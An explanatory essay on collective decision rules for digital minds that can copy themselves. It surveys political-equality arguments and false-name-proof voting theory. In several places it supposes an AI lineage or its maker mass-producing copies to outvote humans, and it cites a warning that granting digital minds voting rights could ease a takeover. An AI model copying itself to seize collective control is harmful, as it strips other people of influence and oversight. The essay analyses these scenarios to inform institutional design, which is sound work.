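# Collective decision rules for populations that can copy themselves

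## Why does one vote per head fail for copyable minds?

A collective decision rule turns many people's choices into one choice that binds them all. The best-known rule in modern democracies gives each adult citizen one vote, and the option with more votes wins. Democratic theorists ask what justifies such rules, and social choice theorists study their formal properties. Both usually start from a fixed list of voters. People have fought over who belongs on that list, but no voter could quickly double it by creating more voters.

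A digital mind is any mind that runs as software on a computer. It could be an emulation (also called an upload, or "em"), which is a working computer model of one particular human brain, or an AI system with a quite different design. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that accurate emulations would be conscious and that some AI systems unlike brains could be. They base this on substrate independence, the thesis that consciousness depends on the right computational structure and can arise in silicon as well as in neurons.

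Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that present neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness they did have would be the wrong kind for personhood. They add that the swarm-like way the most advanced systems work makes this difficulty worse. If they are right, nobody owes these systems a vote, and copying them would not affect elections. The copying problem arises only if some digital minds come to count as persons, with a person's claim to a vote.

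### Copying compared with having children

Copying software is quick and exact, and the copy needs only hardware to run on. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that the number of digital minds can therefore grow exponentially as long as new ones earn enough to pay for their hardware. Population changes that would take humans centuries can then happen within a fraction of one lifetime. Human parents wait nine months for a baby, who then needs many years of care, but a copied mind can immediately do whatever the original could, including make more copies.

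A human family that doubles in number every 25 years needs ten doublings, or 250 years, to grow a thousandfold. *Strange Intelligence* (Schwitzgebel 2026), a draft paper on AI persons whose lives differ radically from human ones, considers limiting each AI person to one duplication a year. Even under that limit, a population of AI persons could grow a thousandfold in ten years.

Governments have tried to shape majorities through births. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) cites Israel's fertility policy, which aims partly to maintain a Jewish majority, and the forced sterilisations by which many countries have tried to shrink parts of their populations. Such policies take a generation to affect elections, and the children may grow up to disagree with whoever wanted them born. Baum observes that if AI systems had standing in a collective choice,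 someone could mass-produce them simply by copying software onto new hardware.

### Bostrom and Shulman's dilemma

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. They offer this proposition, like the rest of their list, very tentatively.

This argument depends partly on how reliably copies vote as their maker does. In a vote between two options, let *p* be the chance that any one copy votes with its maker. On average, *n* copies then add *np* votes to the maker's side and *n*(1 − *p*) to the other, a net gain of *n*(2*p* − 1). If copies voted at random (*p* = 0.5), the gain would be zero for any number of copies. If they agreed with their maker six times in ten, 1,000 copies would bring a net 200 votes, and 5,000 would bring as many as 1,000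 perfectly loyal ones. A maker who can easily produce more copies can therefore make up for weak loyalty. Bostrom and Shulman expect the loyalty to be strong anyway, because copying an AI whose goals make no reference to itself produces agents with identical motives.

Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, describes the dilemma as a conflict of rights, which he calls the "Copy or Vote Paradox". In his example, a machine claims to be self-aware, and nobody can discredit the claim. It cites *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, in which the US Supreme Court called procreation a basic civil right, and demands to copy itself, the only way it knows to reproduce. The copies want to count towards representation in Congress and, eventually, to vote. Granting both demands would overwhelm the system of government, so the machine must lose one of two rights that other persons have, though Calo does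 not say which one.

Regulating creation may seem easier, because humans would probably accept such regulation for themselves. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people producing a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, and they expect that societies would soon restrict births, if only to keep their welfare systems from going bankrupt. They also expect that if humans could make exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions would change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones", for instance by making the creator share one vote with the copies.

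Limiting copying would also cause problems. In *Ideas wanted*, an earlier discussion on the Less Wrong forum about democracy among emulated minds, one participant argued that anyone rich enough to run copies would probably want them even if they brought no extra votes. If every legal copy brings a vote, the state has to keep legal copies scarce. The participant predicted either a huge majority of unlicensed copies without votes or an illegal underworld of copies under brutal repression. This forecast is speculative, but it is a reason to look for voting rules that could work despite copying before relying on a ban.

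### A million duplicates before an election

Schwitzgebel approaches the problem through fairness to the copy. In *New in Draft*, a post with an excerpt from the 2026 paper, an AI person called Shriya buys a second robot body and installs her backup in it while the first body still works. The two Shriyas soon diverge, perhaps with one working as a scientist while the other stays at home with a newborn. If the first deserves rights, the second seems to deserve similar ones, and without a vote she would not be the first one's full equal.

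Then a wealthy "Robo-Elon" makes a million duplicates just in time to register for the November elections. Each duplicate can make the same case as the second Shriya. Robo-Elon could also make the duplicates the day before a census, or send them to apply for unemployment benefits and healthcare subsidies. Schwitzgebel concludes that society must either risk chaos or treat the duplicates worse than they seem to deserve.

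Schwitzgebel's 2015 post *how robots and monsters might break* describes a variant of the strategy in which a being splits into a million individuals, claims a vote and a share of public welfare for each, and then merges back into one individual who has had all the benefits. This would be even cheaper, because the million would need hardware only until the polls closed.

The thread *Ideas wanted* describes the same manoeuvre and contains early sketches of several remedies. The opening post, from a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed claimed virtues of democracy, such as legitimacy, stability and fairness, and asked which of them could survive in a world of copies. One reply proposed that anyone who makes a copy should divide their voting power with it, so that the total never changes. Another proposed giving copies the vote only after they had diverged from the original,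 to which someone answered that designers could build emulations that never diverge. Someone else worried that if a person made 100 clones and each received a hundredth of a vote, of the original's property and of a guaranteed living standard, that share might be too little to survive on.

### False names and real copies

Websites and online communities already face a similar problem, since a single agent can open many accounts and vote from each. Every extra account is a *false name*, or *sybil*, an identity with no additional person behind it. Robo-Elon's duplicates are different because each registration belongs to someone with a life and interests.

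A thousand false names and a thousand like-minded copies have the same effect on a ballot count, because each group adds a thousand identical votes. The difference appears when an official with perfect information corrects the register. The official can remove the false names without taking a vote from anyone entitled to one, but removing the copies would disenfranchise a thousand persons. Even a flawless identity check would give no reason to remove the copies, since each is who they claim to be.

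Copies differ from other voters because one person, by deciding to make them, can settle in advance how a large bloc will vote. That copies think alike is not itself an objection to counting their votes separately, since members of a party or a church often vote alike and nobody proposes to merge their ballots. Whether one person's power to create a bloc justifies giving each copy less than an equal vote depends on what political equality requires.

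It can be unclear whether a copy is a new voter or a false name. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or a further instance of the old one, in which case its vote would be close to one cast under a false name. *Artificial Persons* (2026) raises a deeper doubt. One person, one vote presupposes that persons are discrete and easy to count, but if an AI system can make equivalent copies of itself at will and merge with them again, there may be no clear answer to how many persons it contains. To separate the voting problem from this metaphysical one, we will assume that each copy is a separate person. A *copy* is a mind made by duplicating an existing mind, and a *lineage* is an original mind together with all the copies descended from it.

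### Ada and the thousand

Suppose a population has 1,000 persons who never copy themselves, each a lineage of one, and one digital mind, Ada, whose copies all vote as she does. The *head count* is the number of persons, counting each copy as one. If Ada's lineage has *n* members, its share of the head count is *n*/(1,000 + *n*).

| Members of Ada's lineage | All voters | Lineage's share | Majority vote if the other 1,000 all oppose the lineage |
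|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 0.1% | Ada loses |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% | tie |
| 1,001 | 2,001 | just over 50% | the Adas win |
| 9,000 | 10,000 | 90% | the Adas win |

Under majority rule, the Adas gain full control when their number rises from 1,000 to 1,001. With 1,001 of 2,001 votes, they decide every issue, and the other 1,000 persons have no influence despite casting almost half the votes. Nearly 8,000 more copies would raise the lineage's share to 90% but would not increase its control.

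It takes 1,001 Adas to outvote the other 1,000 voters if they all oppose her, but far fewer if they are divided. Suppose each of the others votes by tossing a fair coin. The gap between their votes for and against Ada's side will typically be a few dozen (the standard deviation is √1,000, or about 32). A lone Ada then gets her way about 51% of the time, while a block of 100 Adas, only 9% of all voters, gets its way more than 99.9% of the time. Real voters do not toss coins, and they might unite against a block they saw forming, but a lineage can still dominate most decisions long before it is a majority.

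Raising the threshold from a simple majority to two-thirds delays Ada by only one doubling. Under the two-thirds rule, Ada's lineage needs 2,000 members to pass whatever it likes. If it starts with one member and keeps doubling, it has 1,024 members after ten doublings, enough for a simple majority, and 2,048 after eleven, enough for two-thirds.

Allowing everyone to copy would not restore equality either. The 1,000 could answer Ada with copies of their own, and the result would then depend on who could pay for more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect constitutions to prevent such a contest. Winning it would justify heavy spending because, as they point out, democratic principles would give a digital supermajority control over transfer payments and the system of property rights.

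### The alternatives and the test

Democratic theory and social choice offer several rules that could replace one vote per head. Sortition chooses decision-makers by lot. Quadratic voting gives each voter a budget of credits, and casting *v* votes on an issue uses *v*² of them. Property-weighted voting attaches votes to a *stake*, a measurable holding such as shares or tokens. Voting by affected interest weights each person's vote by how much the decision affects that person's well-being. Fixed representation gives each lineage or constituency a set number of seats, whatever its size.

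Other responses keep the voting rule but regulate the electorate, by limiting copying, imposing waiting periods or checking identities. Impossibility theorems restrict what any voting rule can do when nobody can tell which voters are copies.

Every rule can be tested by how a lineage's influence changes as its membership grows. Under one vote per head, Ada's share of the votes climbs from 0.1% to 90% as her lineage grows from one member to 9,000, and the lineage controls every majority decision once it has 1,001 members. A rule that fully resisted copying would give the lineage no more influence at 9,000 members than at one, so each of the 9,000 Adas would have, on average, one nine-thousandth of the influence of any other person.

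## What does political equality require for copies?

Political equality is the ideal that the members of a community share power over its decisions as equals. Most people read this as one equal vote each, and the argument for giving every copy a full vote extends that reading to minds that duplicate themselves. It has four premises:

1. Two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have equal moral status, whatever their material and origin.
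2. Members of one political community who have equal moral status have equal political standing.
3. Equal political standing requires an equal vote.
4. A copy is a separate person.

If these claims are true, each of the 9,000 Adas should have the same vote as each of the 1,000 people who never copy. But it also seems clear that nobody should gain power by manufacturing voters, and Ada would do so if all 9,000 votes went her way.

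Corporations offer a precedent for recognizing a legal person without giving it a vote. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that a corporation can sue, but letting it vote could give several votes to whoever runs it. This precedent does not carry over easily to copies. The people behind a corporation can vote for themselves, so they don't lose representation when it can't vote. A copy without a vote would have only the original to represent it, and the two may come to disagree.

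Creating new voters also differs from persuading existing ones. A preacher who converts 1,000 voters gains influence, and few people think this unfair. But the converts could already vote before they met the preacher, and a rival might win them back.

### Status without regard to origin

The premise about moral status combines two principles that Shulman and Bostrom take from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under the *Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination*, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they run on. Under the *Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination*, the same is true if they differ only in how they came into existence.

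The ontogeny principle gives Ada's copy the same standing as Ada, since a new copy differs from her only in its origin. Giving Ada the same standing as her human neighbours requires the substrate principle, which strictly covers only minds that work and feel as humans do, such as accurate emulations. A mind of some other design could qualify under the argument in *Artificial Persons*. The paper starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person is anyone with the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good life. It argues that an AI system with both capacities would be entitled to full enfranchisement, even if it felt nothing.

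Rawls had in mind capacities that someone exercises over a complete life. *Artificial Persons* therefore doubts that an AI instance lasting a few minutes could be a person, although it might be able to suffer. The same doubt would apply to a copy started on the morning of an election and deleted that night.

Many people reject the idea of AI persons. *Artificial Persons* reports that since 2022 a dozen US states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood in advance. Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* treats AI as lacking consciousness and a moral conscience. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which a wide range of political and civil organisations have endorsed, opposes both granting AI systems personhood and designing systems that would deserve it. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) warns that disagreement about AI consciousness could be deep and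 hard to resolve.

These opponents object to digital persons in general, so they would object to Ada as much as to her copies. It is harder to find anyone who accepts Ada as a person but thinks that being a copy lowers a mind's moral status. Bostrom and Shulman mention the philosopher Mary Anne Warren's theory that relationships affect moral status, so that babies and pets have a higher status than their mental capacities alone would give them. A new copy has no relationships of its own yet, but on Warren's theory relationships can only raise a being's status, and mental capacities can be enough on their own. The copy would have sufficient capacities from its first moment.

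### Equal status, unequal power

The step from moral status to political standing is easier to resist. A tourist has the same moral status as the citizens of the country she visits, but she can't vote there. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the philosopher distinguishes the rights people have everywhere as persons from the rights they have as members of a particular political community, including the right to take part in its politics. This distinction would exclude from voting any copies that someone imports just before an election. It gives little reason to exclude Ada's copies, who wake up with her memories, friendships and knowledge of local affairs.

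Some proposals would protect digital people without giving them power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for giving them rights against interference and rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans for damages. But it warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. The right to vote is an obvious example.

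*Artificial Persons* also rejects identical treatment, even though it supports enfranchisement. Rawls's principles of justice assume people of roughly similar powers, none of whom can dominate the rest. A mind that can easily divide into as many agents as its hardware will run may not fit that assumption. The paper concludes that AI persons would have valid claims on society, but that these would differ in content from ours. It leaves open how many votes a mind that can divide this way should have.

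Bostrom and Shulman, who put forward the non-discrimination principles, deny that equal status always calls for equal treatment. A doctor with one dose of a life-saving drug might give it to the younger of two patients, who has more to gain, without implying that the older one has lower status. They apply the same reasoning to copies. If someone illegally mass-produces minds, society might give the resulting copies less political power than similar minds of a different origin. This would weaken the incentive to make such copies and reduce the harm once they exist.

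This exception is consistent with the ontogeny principle, because the principle concerns moral status and the exception concerns legal power. But the copies might not see much difference. They would have less say than other people because of how they came to exist, even though someone else committed the crime. The exception also gives no reason to reduce the votes of copies that Ada makes legally, even though a thousand legal copies would affect a majority vote as much as a thousand illegal ones.

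In *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel instead judges that Shriya's duplicate is not her full equal without a vote. To explain why a vote might matter so much, we need to say what equal votes are for.

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that people should have an equal say in collective decisions. People disagree about what justice requires, and each has a fundamental interest in having their own judgement respected. A society therefore has to treat its members as equals in a way that all of them can see despite their disagreements, which Christiano calls *public equality*. If officials simply enact what they believe to be just, those who disagree cannot see themselves as equals in the result, but everyone can see that they are treated as equals when they have an equal say. Christiano thinks this matters so much that a legislature that barred one innocent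 citizen from voting in an election or two could not defend itself by saying that the wrong was small.

Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, argues that people have a duty to obey a law when everyone had an equal say in making it, because disobeying would fail to respect the others as equals. This argument doesn't give a copy without a vote a reason to obey, since the copy had no equal say.

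Christiano's argument also supports the people whom Ada outvotes. Christiano thinks public equality fails when there is a *persistent minority*, a sizeable group that never or almost never gets its way. Its members can vote but cannot affect law and policy. Once there are 1,001 Adas, the 1,000 other people are a persistent minority. So the reason for giving each copy a vote is also a reason to prevent the copies from deciding everything. Christiano's remedies include partial self-government and strong rights of consultation, neither of which requires taking votes from the majority.

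### Does equal standing mean an equal vote?

Several theorists deny that democracy requires equal votes. Saunders (2010) argues in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* that these three ideas are separate, and that inferring one from another requires further argument. John Stuart Mill, for instance, defended democracy with unequal votes because he thought political participation made citizens more active and virtuous. Those who value democracy only for its results, such as Richard Arneson, would presumably accept whatever distribution of votes produced the best decisions. On that view, a copy's claim to a full vote depends on whether its vote improves the outcome, and the thousandth identical opinion adds little information.

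Bengtson and Nielsen, in *Having Enough of a Say*, contrast political equality with political *sufficiency*, the view that what matters is everyone having enough of a say. They point out that people can be equal by all having nothing, whereas sufficiency sets a minimum. Sufficiency might allow each copy a smaller vote, but any fixed minimum above zero would only delay Ada from outvoting everyone else. If a tenth of an ordinary vote is enough, 10,001 Adas have just over 1,000 votes between them and can outvote the other 1,000 voters. In general, if each copy has at least *f* votes, the lineage outvotes the others once it has more than 1,000/*f* members. Reducing each copy's vote from a full vote to a tenth delays this by fewer than four doublings.

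*Does Political Equality Require Equal Power?* questions whether equal power should be central to political equality, but accepts that unequal power needs special justification. If that is right, a rule that gives copies less power is not automatically wrong, but its supporters have to justify it to everyone, including the copies.

### Four standards

Political equality can mean at least four things, and a rule may satisfy one without satisfying another:

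- *Equal power over outcomes*: each person's vote is as likely as anyone else's to change the result.
- *Equal chance of holding power*: each person is equally likely to be the one who decides.
- *Equal consideration of interests*: a decision gives the same weight to the same gain or loss, whoever bears it.
- *Protection from domination*: no one group gets its way on everything while the others never do.

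Jakobi (2019), in *The Egalitarian Quality of Lottocracy*, argues that an equal chance of selection by lot is as egalitarian as an equally weighted vote. Saunders describes a system in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome. Each voter has the same chance of being decisive, though people who share a popular opinion are more likely to get what they want. Equal consideration doesn't require any power. Young children, for example, should receive it when their parents make decisions. Those who care most about domination worry about the effect of a whole group's votes. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that majoritarians overlook this "power of numbers" and so cannot explain why members of a persistent minority are unequal even though their votes count the same.

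The standards can conflict in a single household. Ada, Ben and Cleo share a house with solar panels. Each evening they choose whether to use the stored electricity to run the computers or heat the rooms. Ada makes three copies of herself, and all four Adas prefer computing. Ben and Cleo prefer heat.

| Rule | Share for each Ada | Share for Ben and for Cleo | Evenings when the Adas get their way |
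|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person, majority wins | 1/6 of the votes | 1/6 of the votes | all |
| One person drawn by lot each evening decides | 1/6 chance of deciding | 1/6 chance of deciding | two-thirds, on average |
| One vote per lineage, majority wins | 1/12 of the votes | 1/3 of the votes | none |

Majority vote gives every resident's ballot the same weight, but it does not give the residents equal power as long as the Adas vote together. Ben and Cleo always lose by four votes to two. If Ben changed his mind, the result would stay the same, but if one Ada changed hers, the vote would be tied.

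Choosing a resident by lot to decide each evening gives everyone the same chance of deciding, and Ben and Cleo get heat on about a third of evenings. Giving each lineage one vote gets them heat every evening, but each Ada then has only a quarter of Ben's vote, and the four Adas never get their way even though they are most of the six residents.

None of these rules takes account of how much the electricity matters to each resident. On a freezing night, Ben and Cleo could fall ill without heat, while the Adas would lose only an evening's work. Equal consideration then favours heat, even though most of the household wants to work. On a mild night it favours the Adas, because four people want to work and the other two could keep warm with jumpers. Christiano says that an equal say is especially suitable where people have roughly equal stakes, and on the freezing night Ben and Cleo have much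 more at stake than the Adas.

### One copy, one person?

All this assumes that each Ada counts as a separate person. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a set of expert forecasts, lists reasons this may be hard to establish. For example, one program can run as several parallel instances, and some copies may run only occasionally. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, which could be a reason for a lineage to share one vote.

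Even if every copy is a person, it may be hard to tell copies from children. Schwitzgebel places exact duplication at one end of a continuum. At the other end, two AI parents blend their starting parameters and raise an infant. In between, prospective parents pick a ready-made adolescent from a library and vary it a little. If children got full votes and copies did not, an AI could add some random changes to each of its copies and call them its children.

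Counting persons equally could also make votes cheap. *New in Draft* imagines someone who saves money by running duplicates at a hundredth of normal speed and asks whether each would deserve a hundredth of a vote. If computing costs fall in proportion to speed, hardware that runs one Ada at normal speed could run 100 slow ones. With a full vote each, the slow copies would have 100 times her voting power, though together they would experience only one year per calendar year.

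### Who answers for the choice to copy?

If a government cuts an innocent citizen's vote to a tenth, she can object that she did nothing to cause this. Ada cannot say the same if she knew before copying herself that the law would reduce her vote, because she could have kept her full vote by not making copies. Her objection to the rule is therefore much weaker than the citizen's, especially if she made the copies to win elections.

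Shulman and Bostrom propose testing any restriction on digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. Their suggestion that a creator share one vote with her duplicates might pass, but the people applying the test are all originals. The test would be fairer if it asked them to suppose that they might wake up as a duplicate. Someone about to copy herself might still accept the rule, since she would expect to remember agreeing to it whether she woke up as the original or the duplicate.

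We don't usually hold children responsible for their parents' choices. If a couple has ten children to strengthen their party, each child still gets a full vote at eighteen. A copy is more closely connected than a child to the decision that created it, because it remembers making that decision. Suppose Ada signs an agreement at noon that each resulting Ada will have half a vote, and copies herself at one o'clock. Both Adas remember signing. Bostrom and Shulman note that we hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and that two instances of an AI can be more alike than a person and her own distant past self. If the agreement binds one of the Adas, it is hard to see why it wouldn't bind the other.

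This argument works best just after copying, and only for a mind that freely chose to copy itself. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, discuss an imaginary emulation called Emma, whose developers reshape her mind during training. They argue that her consent cannot justify this if the training itself produces that consent, and that agreeing at one stage does not guarantee she would still agree after further changes to her mind. They also doubt that the company could make up for disenfranchising her by appointing a welfare officer to defend her interests, because she would still lack a voice in the wider society. A copy that someone edited before it first woke could raise similar objections to an agreement it seemed to remember signing.

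Consent is even less reliable when there is a market for it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass if employers wanted such workers. The same could happen with votes. If only one mind in a million would give up its vote for a job, employers could hire that mind and copy it until most workers had no vote, even though each had agreed to this or remembered agreeing.

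A company or a thief might copy Ada without her consent. Reducing the copies' votes would then penalise the victims, yet Bostrom and Shulman's exception for illegal mass replication seems to cover such cases. A defender of the exception has to argue that everyone else needs protection from whoever made the copies and that no gentler measure would work, because the copies themselves have done nothing to deserve less voting power.

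The case for holding copies to the original's choice also weakens with time. At first, an extra vote for a copy mostly repeats the original's opinion. After ten years of different work and friends, the copy may have political judgements of its own, and Christiano's reason for an equal say applies to it as fully as to anyone. By then the maker may have less to gain, because the copies may vote with her less reliably. A temporary reduction in the copies' voting power is therefore easier to justify than a permanent one, though it would not deter a maker who could design copies that never changed their minds.

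Penalising only the maker might seem fairer, but it would leave the copies able to decide the election. If Ada lost her one vote, her 1,001 obedient copies could still outvote the 1,000 others. Fines or imprisonment might deter her from making the copies, but wouldn't remove their votes if she made them anyway.

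## Can a rule ignore copies it cannot identify?

Officials can reduce the votes of copies only if they can tell which voters are copies. If nobody knows which ballots come from a single lineage, a rule would have to make copying useless without singling out the copies.

Researchers have studied nearly the same problem in online polls, where people use false names instead of copies. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives the example of the "New Seven Wonders of the World" election, in which anyone with an email address could vote online, and anyone with a second address could vote again.

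### Four properties of a voting rule

Suppose five villagers vote on whether to replace their ferry with a bridge. Three want the bridge and two want to keep the ferry, so the bridge wins under majority rule.

A rule is *false-name-proof* if no voter gains by voting under extra identities. Majority rule is not false-name-proof, because a ferry supporter who registers under two more names can turn a 3–2 defeat into a 4–3 win.

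*Participation* means that no voter does better by staying away than by voting. Majority rule has this property, but a turnout requirement can remove it. If the bridge needs a majority and at least five ballots, either ferry supporter can save the ferry by staying home.

*Anonymity* means that swapping voters' names never changes the result, so the mayor's ballot cannot count double. *Neutrality* means that the rule favours no option in advance. A rule that requires two-thirds of the votes to approve the bridge is anonymous but not neutral, because it favours the status quo.

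Definitions of false-name-proofness differ over what the extra ballots may contain. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, require only that nobody gains by repeating their own ballot. Under a *strongly* false-name-proof rule, nobody gains by adding ballots that differ from their own either.

### Why a duplicate ballot changes nothing

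Even the weaker definition has drastic consequences when combined with participation. Let X be the result of a vote in which Ada takes part, and let Y be the result if one more voter, with the same preferences as Ada, casts an identical ballot. Bonifacio and Fioravanti show in a few steps that X and Y must be the same:

1. By false-name-proofness, Ada likes X at least as much as Y. Otherwise she could gain by casting the extra ballot herself under a false name.
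2. By participation, the extra voter likes Y at least as much as X. Otherwise that voter would do better to stay at home.
3. Ada has the same preferences as the extra voter, so she also likes Y at least as much as X.
4. In this model nobody is indifferent between two different options, so X and Y are the same option.

If there are 999 ballots for the bridge and one for the ferry, then by this proof, removing a duplicate bridge ballot doesn't change the result. Removing 998 of them one at a time leaves one ballot on each side, so the rule must give the same result for 999 against 1 as for 1 against 1. The result can depend only on which opinions are present, not on how many people hold each one.

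The result also cannot depend on who holds each opinion. If a newcomer replaces a villager with the same opinion, we can add the newcomer's ballot and then remove the villager's, and neither step changes the result. Bonifacio and Fioravanti use this argument to prove that any rule with both properties is anonymous.

The proof holds even if all 999 are honest people who have never made a copy. The rule must still treat them as one voter, because their ballots look exactly like those of one voter with 998 false names.

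When people vote on several questions at once, copies can gain extra influence even if identical ballots count only once. Suppose the village decides three yes-or-no questions together and approves an item if more than half of the *different* ballots include it. Repeating a ballot has no effect under this rule, which Bonifacio and Fioravanti use in one of their proofs. But four of the eight possible ballots include the bridge. If Ada cares mainly about the bridge, four members of her lineage can all vote for it and be counted separately by answering the other two questions differently.

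Strong false-name-proofness would close this loophole, but almost no rules satisfy it. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a theorem by Bu that strongly false-name-proof rules are anonymous and never reward dishonest voting. Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that no rule can have both properties without using chance if three or more options can win.

### The rules that remain

In the bridge vote, the result can depend only on whether everyone wants the bridge, everyone wants the ferry, or the villagers disagree. If we exclude rules that use chance or fix the result in advance, only two rules satisfy both false-name-proofness and participation. Under one, the village builds the bridge if anyone votes for it, and under the other, it builds the bridge only if everyone does.

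Fioravanti and Massó (2024), in *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences*, find the same two possibilities for elections that settle many yes-or-no questions at once. They assume that voters judge each item on its own merits, that no one gains by voting dishonestly, and that every combination of answers is possible. For each item, the rule must then let any single voter impose it or let any single voter veto it. If change requires unanimity, Ada gains nothing from having 9,000 members, because one member can already block every change, but each of the other 1,000 people has the same veto.

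Neither rule is neutral, since each favours one side whenever people disagree. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no deterministic rule can combine false-name-proofness, participation and neutrality if voters may rank the options in any order. The conflict appears when one villager votes for the bridge and another for the ferry. If they swap opinions, neutrality requires the winner to change, but anonymity requires it to stay the same. Majority rule has this problem only in an exact tie, but a false-name-proof rule with participation has it whenever anyone disagrees, because it must give 999 votes against 1 the same result as 1 against 1.

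When people vote on a number, such as a tax rate or a temperature, the median is a natural compromise, but it is not false-name-proof either, as Fioravanti and Massó point out. Suppose five neighbours want their shared hall at 16, 18, 20, 21 and 22 degrees. The median is 20, but if the neighbour who wants 16 casts four extra ballots, it falls to 16.

Fioravanti and Massó describe a repair by Todo and colleagues, which adds fixed ballots for a default, one fewer than the number of voters. If the default is 19 degrees, the hall stays at 19 unless all five neighbours want it warmer or all five want it cooler. If they all want it warmer, the temperature rises only to the lowest anyone asked for. Extra ballots no longer help, but one neighbour who likes the default can keep the hall at 19.

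A less extreme rule can favour the status quo if the number of false names is limited. Suppose a fraction *s* of the ballots is fake and at least half of the genuine voters oppose a change. The change can then receive at most (1 − *s*)/2 + *s* = (1 + *s*)/2 of all ballots, so requiring more than this stops the fakes from forcing it through. But if the fakes oppose a change that every genuine voter wants, the change receives 1 − *s* of the ballots, which exceeds the threshold only if *s* is below one-third. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports the same limit from work by Shahaf and colleagues. Ada's lineage would pass one-third of the electorate at 501 members, after nine doublings, so this protection works only if something else limits copying.

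A coin toss can restore neutrality. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every neutral rule, with or without chance, under which nobody gains by staying away or by casting extra ballots of any kind. Each of these rules picks an option at random with some fixed probability, which may be zero. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks the one every voter prefers, or tosses a fair coin if the voters disagree.

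With only two options and no completely random choice, this becomes a simple *unanimity rule*, under which an option wins if every vote is for it and a coin toss decides otherwise. Conitzer and Yokoo check the rule by considering a voter who wants A. If nobody else votes for B, her one honest vote secures A. If the others vote for both options, a coin toss decides whatever she does. If the others all vote for B, her first vote forces a coin toss and a second changes nothing.

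The drawback is that a side with 100 votes against 1 has only a 50% chance of winning. With ten options, even everyone's first choice wins at most one time in five, because a random pair of options usually leaves it out.

Ada gets her way half the time against 1,000 opponents, whether she votes alone or as a lineage of 9,000. Copying therefore gains her nothing, but alone she has far more influence than one person in 1,001 should have. Every ballot has the same weight, but any large electorate will have some disagreement, and then almost nobody can change anything by voting differently. This is close to the equality that Bengtson and Nielsen describe, in which people are equal because they all have nothing.

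### Charging for extra votes

All these results assume that extra votes are free. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) instead assume that each voter has one free vote and must pay at least *c* for each additional one. They measure *c* as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If Ada would gain $1,000 from winning and an extra vote costs her $150, *c* is 0.15.

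Majority rule remains vulnerable unless *c* is at least one-half, because one extra vote can turn a tie, with its 50% chance, into certain victory. Wagman and Conitzer therefore make the chance of winning rise gradually. If both options have votes and A is level or ahead, A wins with probability

min(1, 1/2 + *c* × lead),

where the lead is the number of votes by which A is ahead. Otherwise B wins. If all the votes are for one option, that option wins outright. For *c* = 0.15, A's chances are:

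| Votes for A | 0 for B | 1 for B | 2 for B | 3 for B | 4 for B | 5 for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 35% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 95% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 80% | 65% | 50% |

Suppose A has three votes and B has one, which gives A an 80% chance of winning. If one of A's supporters buys another vote, the chance rises to 95%. The extra 15 percentage points are worth 0.15 to that supporter, exactly what the vote costs. Another vote would also cost 0.15 but add only five points.

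No neutral rule that satisfies participation and is safe from bought votes can favour the leading option more strongly than Wagman and Conitzer's rule. Neutrality requires each option to have a 50% chance in a tie. From there, each further vote can raise the leading option's chance by at most *c*, the cost of a vote, since otherwise someone would gain by buying one. Wagman and Conitzer's rule adds exactly *c* each time until the chance reaches 100%.

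With a large electorate, the rule behaves almost like majority rule. At *c* = 0.15, chance affects the result only if the lead is three votes or fewer. If 1,001 voters choose sides by tossing fair coins, the lead is typically a few dozen votes, and it is three or fewer in about one election in ten. With 1,000,001 voters, this happens in about one election in 300. The typical lead grows with the electorate, while the lead that guarantees victory stays at 1/(2*c*). Wagman and Conitzer prove that the probability of selecting the majority's choice therefore approaches 1.

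### When supporters share the cost

This rule protects against a voter who buys extra votes alone, but not against voters who coordinate. Suppose two people support A, two support B, and *c* is again 0.15. If both of A's supporters agree to buy one extra vote, A leads by two and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%. Each of them gains 0.30 and pays 0.15, though neither would have profited from buying a vote alone.

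Wagman and Conitzer also derive the best rule that is safe from such groups. If A has *x* votes, up to *x* supporters might be sharing the cost of the next one, so that vote may add at most *c*/*x* to A's chance. When A has *a* votes and B has a smaller number *b*, but not zero, A wins with probability

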